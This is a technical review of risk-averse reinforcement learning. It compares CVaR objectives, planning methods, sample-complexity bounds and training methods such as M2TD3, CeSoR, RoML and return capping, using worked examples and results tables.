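Iterated CVaR isn't always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose patients have a 1% chance of dying on each of 20 days under every policy. Death scores 0, and survivors score 100 under one of the policies. About 18% of patients die, so static CVaR at α = 0.15 is 0 under every policy. Iterated CVaR at the same level raises the daily risk of death only to 1 in 15, which gives that policy a value of 100 × (14/15)²⁰, or about 25. When an unavoidable risk builds up in small steps like this, the iterated version can still rank policies by how well survivors do, even if the policies tie under the static version.

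Iterated CVaR is also easier to plan with. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) shows that it is equivalent to a robust problem in which an adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. The adversary chooses separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, so backward planning works and the best policy needs no memory.

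An optimal policy for static CVaR generally needs memory. A patient whose earlier treatment went well may already be certain to stay out of the tail, so the policy can take a risk with them that it shouldn't take with another patient in the same state. Backward planning therefore requires adding some summary of the past to the state.

### A flaw in planning with a budget

Chow, Tamar and colleagues added the adversary's remaining budget to the state, which ACReL also tracks. For every combination of state and budget, their method finds the best action against an adversary that divides the budget among the possible next states in the most harmful way. The budget can take any value in a range, so the method uses a grid of budget values and interpolates between them. They concluded that a fine enough grid would give the optimal policy, and many later methods relied on this.

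Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that it can fail however fine the grid is. Their counterexample has a single decision and α = 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one, it always receives 10. In the other, it chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 otherwise.

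With the safe action, the worst half of returns are all 0, so CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of the −50s, which have an overall probability of 0.2, and 10s for the remaining 0.3, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Randomising between the actions doesn't help, so the true optimum is 0.

The budget method gives 4. Let ζ be the weight the adversary puts on the state with the choice. The adversary's expected score is then

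- with the safe action: 10 − 10ζ
- with the risky action: 10 − 60ζ if ζ is at most 0.4, and 90ζ − 50 if it is higher.

The method lets the agent pick the better action for each ζ, which is the safe one below 0.6 and the risky one above it. The adversary can therefore do no better than ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4. But the adversary is imaginary, and a real agent in that state has no ζ to respond to. It has to choose an action in advance, and the best it can guarantee is 0. The two actions also look equally good at ζ = 0.6, so the method may return the risky one.

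In general, the method minimises over the adversary's choices after maximising over the agent's, and this reversed order can produce a value that no policy achieves. The method still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, because there is then no maximisation over the agent's choices. Hau and colleagues list several methods that inherited the flaw, including the one that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed for environments such as the taxis' uncertain traffic. They also prove that a similar decomposition works for quantiles of the return. A quantile can be written as a maximum over ways of dividing up the tail level, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result. Backward planning can therefore maximise a quantile of the return in a known environment, although maximising a quantile over models is NP-hard.

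An older method, which Wang and colleagues take from Bäuerle and Ott, avoids the problem by tracking reward. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula:

1. Choose a target b for the total return.
2. After each reward, subtract it from b, and treat what is left as part of the state.
3. At the end of the episode, count whatever is left as the shortfall, or 0 if the agent has met the target.
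4. Work backwards to find, for every state and remaining target, the action with the lowest expected shortfall.
5. Repeat for other starting targets, and choose the one with the highest value of b minus the expected shortfall divided by α.

In the counterexample, a target of 10 leaves an expected shortfall of 5 with the safe action and 12 with the risky one. The formula gives 10 − 5/0.5 = 0, and no other target gives more. Researchers had considered this method inefficient because the remaining target can take a continuous range of values. Wang and colleagues round rewards to a grid to keep the computation manageable.

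### Needless caution outside the tail

Even a policy with the best possible CVaR can be needlessly cautious. Two policies may have the same tail but very different outcomes outside it, and CVaR doesn't distinguish between them. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, found that the budget method chooses badly between such policies. If the adversary gives no weight to some state, the method no longer limits the adversary there, so the agent plans for the worst case, however unlikely it is.

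In the example, outcomes are costs and α = 0.1. One episode in ten leads to a state with an expected cost of 10. The others lead to a state with three actions, and the adversary gives this state no weight. One of the actions can bring the total cost to 20, which would raise CVaR. The other two never bring it above 10, so the agent can take either without raising CVaR. The budget method chooses the one with the lower maximum cost, even though the other has a lower average cost.

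Rigter and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the lowest mean cost among those with the best CVaR. The agent follows the budget method until it reaches a situation to which the adversary assigns zero probability. From then on, it minimises the expected cost using only actions that keep the cost so far plus the worst possible remaining cost at or below the quantile where the tail begins. An episode cannot enter the tail after this switch, so CVaR stays the same.

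They tested this on four problems with 20,000 episodes each. The table gives costs at α = 0.20, written as CVaR / mean.

| Problem | Budget method | With the second objective | Mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking a shop | 360.7 / 272.5 | 360.3 / 250.1 | 370.5 / 235.6 |
| Betting game | 92.0 / 83.0 | 91.9 / 75.6 | 97.4 / 58.3 |
| Submarine treasure hunt | 422.3 / 349.5 | 422.8 / 340.1 | 453.1 / 315.2 |
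| Driving across Los Angeles (minutes) | 172.1 / 134.1 | 171.6 / 132.8 | 217.9 / 120.2 |

The second objective lowered the mean cost in every problem and left CVaR almost unchanged. In the betting game, a jackpot usually guarantees that the player will stay out of the tail. The player then stops betting under the budget method but bets aggressively under the new one. At α = 0.02, the shop's average profit rose from 114 to 150, and its profit in the worst 2% of runs stayed at about 13.

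The first stage uses the budget method, so by Hau and colleagues' result its CVaR may not be the best achievable. The comparison still shows that the old method gave up average performance without improving CVaR. A planner that tracks reward could break ties in the same way.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study another tail-average objective for systems that run indefinitely, such as energy storage. It averages the worst single-period costs once the system has settled into a steady pattern, so a run of bad periods counts the same as an equal number of isolated ones. Changing the policy also changes the quantile where the tail begins, so their method has to learn the policy and the quantile together. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy, but only if it gets close enough to such a policy late in training.

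### How much data each objective needs

If the environment is unknown, the agent also has to learn it. One measure of the difficulty is the total shortfall over K episodes, where each episode's shortfall is the best achievable CVaR minus the CVaR of the policy the agent tries. With S states, A actions and total returns between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm has a total shortfall of at least order √(SAK/α). The number of episodes needed for a given average shortfall therefore grows as 1/α, so lowering α from 0.20 to 0.01 multiplies that number by 20. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm matches this bound if returns vary continuously and is otherwise within a factor of 1/√α of it.

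The proof uses pairs of options that are hard to tell apart but have very different tail averages. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 95% of cases and another in 96%, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second a CVaR of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, a gap 20 times as large as the gap in success rates.

Iterated CVaR can require far more data. Du and colleagues construct problems with A actions and H steps per episode in which the total shortfall over K episodes must be at least of order √(AK/α^(H−1)), where α is the tail fraction. At α = 0.20 and H = 5, the factor 1/α^(H−1) is 625, which makes this bound 25 times larger than it would be without that factor. The repeated tail averages can make the score depend on a state that the agent rarely reaches, so it has few chances to learn what to do there.

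A simulator that can start from any state removes this obstacle. Deng and colleagues show that about SA / (α²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) simulated steps are then enough to come within ε of the best iterated CVaR, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If α is at least the discount factor γ, the number falls to SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as for the mean.

The worst case can be the easiest to learn, even though these bounds go to infinity as α approaches 0. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero probability of any transition. Once α is at or below p_min, the tail contains only the worst possible next state, so iterated CVaR becomes the lowest total reward that can occur. Deng and colleagues prove that about SA/p_min simulated steps are enough to find the exact optimum, and that some problems require that many.

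The minimum takes fewer samples to find because the agent only has to see each possible outcome once, without measuring how often it occurs. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating that probability to within a tenth of a percentage point with the same confidence would take about 38,000 samples.

Du and colleagues found the same advantage without a simulator. Their algorithm values each action by the worst next state it has seen so far. This estimate can be too high if a worse state hasn't appeared yet, but never too low. An overrated action looks attractive, so the agent keeps trying it until the worse state appears. The total shortfall stays below a constant however many episodes follow, although the constant is large if some transitions are rare. The agent can't easily tell when it has finished learning, because an outcome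 it has never seen may be rare or impossible.

In the hospital, this objective would take little data to learn but be almost useless, because the worst possible outcome is death under every policy. Max-min on task values can still rank the policies for treatable patients, but the agent has to estimate each task's average outcome. If 40% of frail patients die under policy B and the rest reach 100, observing six patients gives a 95% chance of seeing a death, while estimating the group's average of 60 to within one point takes about 9,200 patients.

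## How each objective behaves in training

The results on planning and data cover problems small enough to list their states in a table. On larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network. Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each following an estimate of the gradient, the direction that should raise the objective. This estimate comes from a limited batch of episodes and can be so poor that training on the minimum or the tail average produces a lower minimum or tail average than training on the plain mean.

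### Gradient steps against the worst setting

Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, train simulated robots for the worst combination of settings such as mass and friction. The settings stay fixed during an episode, so each combination is a task. Their method, M2TD3, builds on a standard one called TD3, which has two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the return that will follow an action. In M2TD3 the critic also takes the settings as an input, so it can predict how the same action would turn out on a heavier robot. Training repeats these steps:

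1. Run the policy in a setting close to one of five candidates for the worst setting, and store the experience.
2. Update the critic on stored experience from many settings.
3. Find the candidate with the lowest predicted return under the current policy.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise that prediction, and change the candidate slightly to lower it.
5. Replace any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

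Step 4 updates both sides at once, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained the protagonist and the adversary in turn. Tanabe and colleagues show why this can matter with the function y² − x² + cxy, where one player picks x to maximise it and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns moving to their best replies, x becomes cy/2 and then y becomes −cx/2. At c = 3, each round multiplies y by −2.25, so the players move further from the solution. Small simultaneous steps spiral in towards it. Neural networks don't produce such simple functions, so M2TD3 isn't guaranteed to find the best policy either.

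The main comparison was with domain randomisation, which draws settings at random and trains on the average. Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of 19 tasks. They tested every policy on a grid of up to 1,000 combinations of settings, running 30 episodes per combination. The table gives six of the tasks.

| Robot and settings varied | M2TD3: worst | Randomisation: worst | M2TD3: mean | Randomisation: mean |
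|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two settings | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Inverted pendulum, one | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Walker, two | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Half-cheetah, one | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Half-cheetah, one, narrow range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper, one, narrow range | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

M2TD3 had the better worst-case return on 13 tasks and domain randomisation on 6, even though domain randomisation doesn't optimise for the worst case. Four of those six differences are within the noise, and the two clear ones are on the tasks with a narrow range of settings. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising an average, so M2TD3 ends with a somewhat worse policy. When returns barely change across the range, a high average implies a high minimum, so the better-trained policy scores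 higher on both.

The experiments also show that giving the adversary too much freedom can reduce worst-case return. M3DDPG, an earlier method, trains the policy for settings that can change at every time step. On 17 of the 19 tasks, M3DDPG had a lower worst-case return than a version of M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm. On the inverted pendulum, M2TD3's worst-case return fell from 822 to 577 when it tracked one candidate setting instead of five. With only one candidate, the policy can become robust around that setting and remain weak elsewhere.

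### One worst case at a time

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) avoids training against a moving adversary. Its method, IWOCS, first trains a policy for a single environment. It then searches for the environment where this policy does worst, trains a specialist for that environment, and adds the specialist to a collection. In every state, each specialist proposes an action and predicts the return in its own environment, and the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted return. IWOCS then searches for the combined policy's worst environment and repeats the process until it finds nothing worse.

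The approach assumes that the highest return a policy can guarantee across all environments equals the highest return achievable in the hardest one. This holds for rectangular uncertainty sets but not for some lists of tasks. For the two diseases with identical symptoms, a policy specialised for either one achieves 100 on it, but no single policy guarantees more than 50 across both. The settings of the simulated robots aren't rectangular either, so the tests show only how well the method works when the theory behind it doesn't apply.

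Zouitine and colleagues gave IWOCS the same total number of simulated steps as M2TD3 and tested it on 11 of the same tasks. They rescaled the worst-case returns so that TD3 trained in one environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. On this scale, domain randomisation averaged 0.70 and IWOCS 1.88. With an exhaustive search for the worst environment, IWOCS averaged 2.04 and beat all earlier methods on seven tasks.

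Most of this lead comes from the two hopper tasks, where IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64. Over the other nine tasks it averaged 1.08, about level with M2TD3. On one ant task it scored −0.27, worse than training in a single environment. IWOCS also uses a different base algorithm, which may explain part of the difference. Its result also depends on the random start. On the humanoid stand-up task, four of ten runs stopped after one round with a worst case of about 57,000, while the other six reached 69,000 to 75,000.

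### What an adversary costs

A second learning agent takes extra time to train. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, timed several methods on the half-cheetah with the same number of steps and network size. The adversaries falsify what the agent observes instead of changing its task, but the extra work is similar. Two methods that train a second agent took 2.1 and 3.9 times as long as PPO, a standard method with no adversary. The authors' own method, Advis, took 1.4 times as long as PPO with a batch size similar to the other methods'. It reuses ordinary episodes, giving more weight to those that would be more likely under attack.

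They also found that a measured worst case depends heavily on how thoroughly the tester searches for it. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were rarely the best against another, so an agent tested against only a few attackers can look safer than it is. The worst cases measured for M2TD3 and IWOCS can also be misleading, since a grid of settings can miss the worst one.

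Even with so many attackers, the ranking of methods depended on the objective. Andam and colleagues computed the tail average over attackers. On a walking task, Advis did best when the tail held the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer. With a larger tail, Advis did worse than a simpler method that keeps the policy's actions similar when its observations change slightly.

### The gradient of a tail average

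CVaR training needs no second agent. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a gradient estimator that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived in 2015 for the CVaR of individual returns. It takes a batch of N episodes with returns R₁, …, R_N and estimates the α-quantile q̂ from them. For each episode, let g_i be the direction of change in the parameters that makes the actions taken in that episode more likely. The estimate is then

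gradient of CVaR(α) ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (R_i − q̂) g_i,

where the sum includes only episodes with R_i ≤ q̂. Every factor R_i − q̂ is zero or negative, so each step makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. The lower the return, the stronger the push.

At α = 0.05, only the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 400 contribute to the estimate. Its variance is about 1/α times what it would be if every episode came from the tail, so training needs roughly 20 times as many episodes for the same precision. EPOpt, which also trains on the worst episodes, was unstable when it started with a small α.

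The estimator also rules out the usual way of reducing noise. Methods that maximise the mean subtract a baseline from each return, normally a critic's prediction, so that an episode counts as good or bad relative to what the agent could expect. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all returns sum to 1 whatever the policy does. The probability of a return below a fixed point q has no such constraint. If the estimator subtracts a baseline b instead of the true quantile q, its expected value is off by

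((q − b)/α) × the gradient of the probability that the return is at most q.

When b is below q, this error pushes the policy towards more returns in the tail. Suppose the tail returns lie between 20 and 40, with q = 40. Subtracting q gives the correct factors, which run from −20 to 0. Subtracting a baseline of b = 10 instead gives factors from 10 to 30, so every step makes these bad episodes more likely. Researchers therefore either do without a critic, which leaves the gradients noisy, or use one and accept the bias, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did.

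Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, instead trained a critic to predict the mean Q and standard deviation σ of the return that follows each action. If returns follow a normal distribution, then

CVaR(α) = Q − σ φ(z)/α,

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At α = 0.05 this is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The formula printed in the paper evaluates the density and the cumulative probability at α itself, which gives only 0.77 standard deviations. If the code does the same, the agents were less cautious than their nominal tail level.

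Even so, the method worked in simulated left turns and motorway merges. A single network took α as an input, and lower values led to fewer collisions and longer waits for a gap. Tang and colleagues had first tried raising the penalty for a collision from 50 to about 1,000, but the resulting agents often never attempted the manoeuvre.

### When the gradient disappears

The gradient estimate is 0 when every episode in the tail has the same return, because R_i − q̂ is 0 for each of them. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) say that a policy has a tail barrier of width β if the lowest fraction β of its returns are identical. If β is larger than α, a small change in the policy can't change CVaR.

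A barrier can come from hopeless tasks, in which case all policies are truly tied, but it can also stop training at a policy that could improve. In the full hospital, 17% of patients die under policy A and 11% under policy B. At α = 0.15, the CVaR of individual returns is higher under B. But once a network has learned policy A, the worst 15% of a batch usually contains only deaths, so the training updates don't move it towards B.

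Training escapes a barrier only if a batch happens to contain unusually few episodes with the lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, over n training steps with N episodes each,

probability of escape ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For a million steps with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. On average, 100 of the 400 episodes have the lowest return, and escape requires a batch with no more than about 20. Larger batches make this less likely, so they don't help. The bound is useful only for wide barriers, because with the same n and N it exceeds 1 unless β is at least 13 percentage points above α. The hospital's barrier is only 2 points wider than its tail, so a batch's tail will sometimes include a few survivors and produce a gradient.

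Greenberg and colleagues call the resulting failure "blindness to success", and the Guarded Maze shows how it happens. An agent walks through a small maze to a target worth 16 points, losing a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone with a 20% chance of a guard, who takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The agent therefore loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard, fewer than it would lose to the extra steps of the long route. But in the worst 5% of crossings the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long route is much better at α = 0.05.

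With the standard estimator, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long route during training. None of them contributed to the gradient, because they were never among the worst 5%. In most batches, every episode in the worst 5% reached neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. At one stage, as many as 90% of all episodes ended this way. The agent didn't learn the long route, despite taking it thousands of times.

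### Bad conditions and good actions

An episode can go badly because conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly. A cautious agent should train on many episodes with bad conditions, but it has to learn from the actions that worked in them. CeSoR, the method in the 2022 paper, separates these two causes with a schedule for the tail level and a sampler for the conditions.

The schedule starts by training on all episodes and narrows the tail gradually. With M training steps in total, the tail level at step m is

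α′ = max( α, 1 − (1 − α) · m / (0.8M) ),

which falls in a straight line from 1 to α over the first 80% of training and then stays there. At the start no barrier can be wider than the tail, so successful episodes contribute to the gradient.

The sampler controls some of the conditions, such as the chance of a guard and the average payment. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique for producing rare events. After each batch, it shifts the distribution towards the conditions in roughly the worst fifth of episodes. Each episode's weight is the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability, which corrects for the shift. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original distribution, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

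Neither the sampler nor the schedule worked alone in the Guarded Maze. With only the sampler, the agent still failed to learn from successful episodes. With only the schedule, it learned the short route while training on nearly all episodes, and kept taking that route when the tail narrowed. With both, the early batches contained many costly guards, so the long route looked better even while α′ was close to 1. Starting from a policy trained on the mean didn't help the standard estimator either, because that policy also took the short route. Once the CeSoR agent avoided the guard, his price no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to the original conditions.

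CeSoR also did better in two other tests at small tail levels. In a driving game at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic leader that very occasionally braked hard. CeSoR's tail-average cost was 28% lower than that of the other methods. Its agent kept a longer distance from the leader and avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on the mean had. Training with the standard CVaR estimator did worse than training on the mean, even when judged by CVaR.

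In the other test, an agent rented servers to handle user requests. The agent trained with the standard estimator kept eight servers running at all times, while the CeSoR agent kept five and added more during peaks.

The main limitation is that someone must be able to control the training conditions and choose a suitable family of distributions for them. This is usually possible in a simulator, but a hospital can't increase its share of frail patients for the sake of training. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) also points out that when the best cautious policy is very different from the policy with the best average return, training may get stuck near the second policy before the schedule narrows the tail.

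### RoML and the tail of tasks

Greenberg and colleagues' *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, published a year after CeSoR, optimises the CVaR of task values instead of the CVaR of individual returns. This removes the bias that comes from using a critic. Each task is drawn at random before the agent acts, so the policy can change the probability of a low return but not the probability of a task. The worst fraction α of tasks therefore keeps the same probability when the policy changes slightly.

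As the policy improves, some tasks leave the tail and others enter. At the boundary, though, all tasks have the same value, so swapping them doesn't affect the gradient. Within each task in the tail, the estimator uses good returns as well as bad ones. The probabilities of all returns on a task sum to 1, so subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average, just as when maximising the mean. The gradient for a task is the ordinary one:

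gradient of CVaR(α) ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (R_i − b) g_i,

where the sum runs over the tail tasks in a batch of N and b can be any critic's prediction. The steps can now encourage good actions on hard tasks, instead of only discouraging bad ones.

In theory, tasks are ranked by their average score over many episodes. In the experiments, each task in a batch got a single run of a few episodes, so a bad score could still be due to chance.

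The simple version of the method, CVaR-ML, draws N tasks, keeps the αN with the lowest returns and trains on those. It still wastes most of the data. RoML, short for Robust Meta RL, changes which tasks the agent faces instead:

1. Draw N tasks, most from an adjustable distribution and the rest from the original one.
2. Run the policy on each task and record its return.
3. Train on all N tasks with any existing method for learning across tasks.
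4. Weight each task by its original probability divided by its adjusted one, and use the weights to estimate the α-quantile of returns under the original distribution.
5. Find the return that marks off the lowest 20% of the batch, and take whichever of the two thresholds is higher.
6. Refit the adjustable distribution to the tasks with returns at or below that threshold, using the same weights.

If the sampler drew exactly the worst fraction α of tasks, every run would contribute to the gradient, and the gradient's variance would fall by a factor of at least 1/α compared with CVaR-ML. In practice the sampler only approximates this, and step 3 doesn't use the weights, so RoML optimises something close to CVaR.

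In a small test, an agent could reach its goal by a slippery bridge over an abyss or by a longer way round, and rain made the bridge more dangerous. An agent trained to maximise mean return crossed the bridge and occasionally fell. Agents trained with CVaR-ML and RoML at α = 0.01 both took the longer way, and the RoML agent learned to do so much faster.

The main tests, at α = 0.05, used simulated robots that had to cope with different speeds, targets, body masses and other physical properties. Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to two existing methods, VariBAD and PEARL, without changing their settings. They tested VariBAD in 12 environments and PEARL in 6, with 30 training runs each. The version with RoML had the higher CVaR in all 18 comparisons. The table shows a selection of these results.

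| Environment and base method | CVaR: base | CVaR: with RoML | Mean: base | Mean: with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Half-cheetah, ten properties, version b (VariBAD) | 1,536 | 1,697 | 1,984 | 1,950 |
| Humanoid, mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, target position (VariBAD) | −500 | −454 | −229 | −224 |
| Ant, several body properties (VariBAD) | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
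| Half-cheetah, mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| Half-cheetah, ten properties, version a (PEARL) | 1,140 | 1,141 | 1,843 | 1,783 |

The gains ranged from 17%, for the half-cheetah's mass, to almost nothing. Several are too small to mean much individually, but all 18 comparisons showed one. The mean improved slightly in 5 comparisons and fell in the other 13, usually by a few per cent. Training took no longer than with the base method.

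CVaR-ML, the simple version, failed badly in all six half-cheetah environments. On the mass task it reached a CVaR of 38, compared with 438 for PAIRED, the regret-based method, 902 for CeSoR, and 1,072 for VariBAD, which doesn't aim at the tail. Longer training didn't help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that CVaR-ML failed because each step used too few tasks.

CVaR-ML's failure seems specific to reinforcement learning. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, used nearly the same method in supervised learning. They estimated the quantile from each batch, trained only on the tasks beyond it, and reported better results on the worst tasks. A likely reason is that a supervised learner gets the correct answer for every example, however badly it is doing. A robot that keeps falling over has to discover a better action by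 itself, and it may find one only on the easier tasks that CVaR-ML discards.

### Is any hard task good enough?

An ablation replaced RoML's sampler with a cruder adversary that drew 100 tasks at the start of training, kept the five with the lowest returns, and drew only from those five from then on. The table gives CVaR at α = 0.05 on the half-cheetah.

| Properties varied | VariBAD | Crude adversary | RoML |
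|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 839 | 935 |
| Ten properties, version a | 1,126 | 1,056 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, version b | 1,536 | 1,340 | 1,697 |
| Ten properties, version c | 988 | 978 | 999 |

The crude adversary did not meaningfully improve on VariBAD in any environment and did clearly worse in two. An untrained robot fails nearly everywhere, so its five lowest returns are weak evidence of which tasks will be hard later. Five fixed tasks also leave out most of the tail. The result supports using a sampler that keeps updating and covers the whole tail. It doesn't show that max-min training fails in general, because M2TD3 also keeps updating its candidates.

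A weakness of RoML's sampler is that it favours hopeless tasks, because they always have the lowest returns. Without a sampler, a batch of N = 400 episodes with a tail level of α = 0.06 and an unavoidable share of p₀ = 0.05 has 24 episodes in its tail. About 20 of these are hopeless, so the agent can learn from only about 4. The number of hopeless episodes varies by chance, and in about one batch in five it reaches 24 or more, which leaves nothing useful in the tail.

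A perfect sampler would fill the batch with tail tasks in the same proportions, so about 67 of the 400 episodes would be useful, compared with 4 before. The other 333 would still go to hopeless tasks, where the policy makes no difference. If α is at or below p₀, every task in the tail is hopeless, so the agent learns less as the sampler improves.

The choice of distribution can make this worse. In the robot experiments, the sampler's distributions had at most one peak for each property. If a robot is too heavy to walk at one end of the range and unsteady at the other, a distribution with one peak will concentrate on the heavy end. RoML draws a fifth of each batch from the original distribution in these environments, which keeps some unsteady robots in training. Greenberg and colleagues did not test on a benchmark built to include hopeless tasks, though such tasks are part of their argument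 against max-min.

### Using every episode

More recent methods are designed to use all the data without controlling the environment. Mead and colleagues (2025) introduced return capping, which trains on every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. They prove that a policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR, as long as C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns.

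The result follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. For a fixed cap C, the capped return is C minus the shortfall below C, so maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall. In the hospital example, with a cap of 60, the average capped return is 51 under policy A and 57 under policy B.

The right cap isn't known in advance because it depends on the policy that training is meant to find. The method therefore moves the cap a little towards the current policy's quantile after each step. In the hospital example, the cap can be quite inaccurate, since B has the higher capped average for any cap between 20 and 82.5. Above 82.5, A has the higher capped average, just as it has the higher mean. At 20 or below, A and B tie because even A's frail patients reach the cap.

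Early in training, the current policy's quantile is low, so the cap can be too low as well. If nearly all returns are at or above the cap, the gradient vanishes again. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of a very cautious policy, such as one that never bets in a gambling game. They also spread the capped return over the episode by giving the agent, at each step, only the increase in its capped running total. This makes it easier to tell which actions earned the reward. In their tests, which included driving, betting and versions of the Guarded Maze, return capping did better than both the standard estimator and a PPO version of that estimator.

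Hopeless tasks disrupt training less here than in RoML, because this method doesn't sample them more often. With p₀ = 0.05, about 380 of 400 episodes remain informative. If α is at or below p₀, the correct cap in the hospital example is 0 and all policies tie. With a minimum cap of 30, the hospital would still select B over A, but it would be optimising a wider tail than the one it had chosen.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and α. Their objective is

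(1 − ω) · CVaR(α) + ω · (average of the quantiles from 0 to α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the best policy doesn't change, but the method estimates their gradients differently. The first uses the standard estimator. The second learns the quantiles by backward updates from one state to the next, which is possible for quantiles of the return and uses all the data, including successful episodes. In tests where the cautious choice was known, the combination learned much faster than the standard estimator and consistently did better than other methods. It learns policies without memory, though, and the best policy for CVaR generally needs some.

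Luo and Delage also describe two other ways to use more of the data. The first mixes a cautious policy with a policy trained on the mean return, and works mainly when the two agree in most states. The second trains a network to predict the probability that an episode will end in the tail, then scales each reward by that probability.

Work on task samplers has continued. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) treats prioritising difficult tasks as a way to optimise CVaR. *Fast and Robust* (2025) reports much more robust adaptation to new tasks but warns that failures remain possible and could have serious consequences in real use.

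The same problems arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, GRPO gets no gradient from them, just as a tail-average objective gets none when all the returns in its tail are equal. RoML tends to oversample impossible tasks. The sampler of Ramesh and colleagues avoids this by looking for questions with both right and wrong answers, since a question that the model sometimes answers correctly is not impossible. But a type of question that the model never answers correctly could still use up the sampling budget, because its low reward gives it a high weight.
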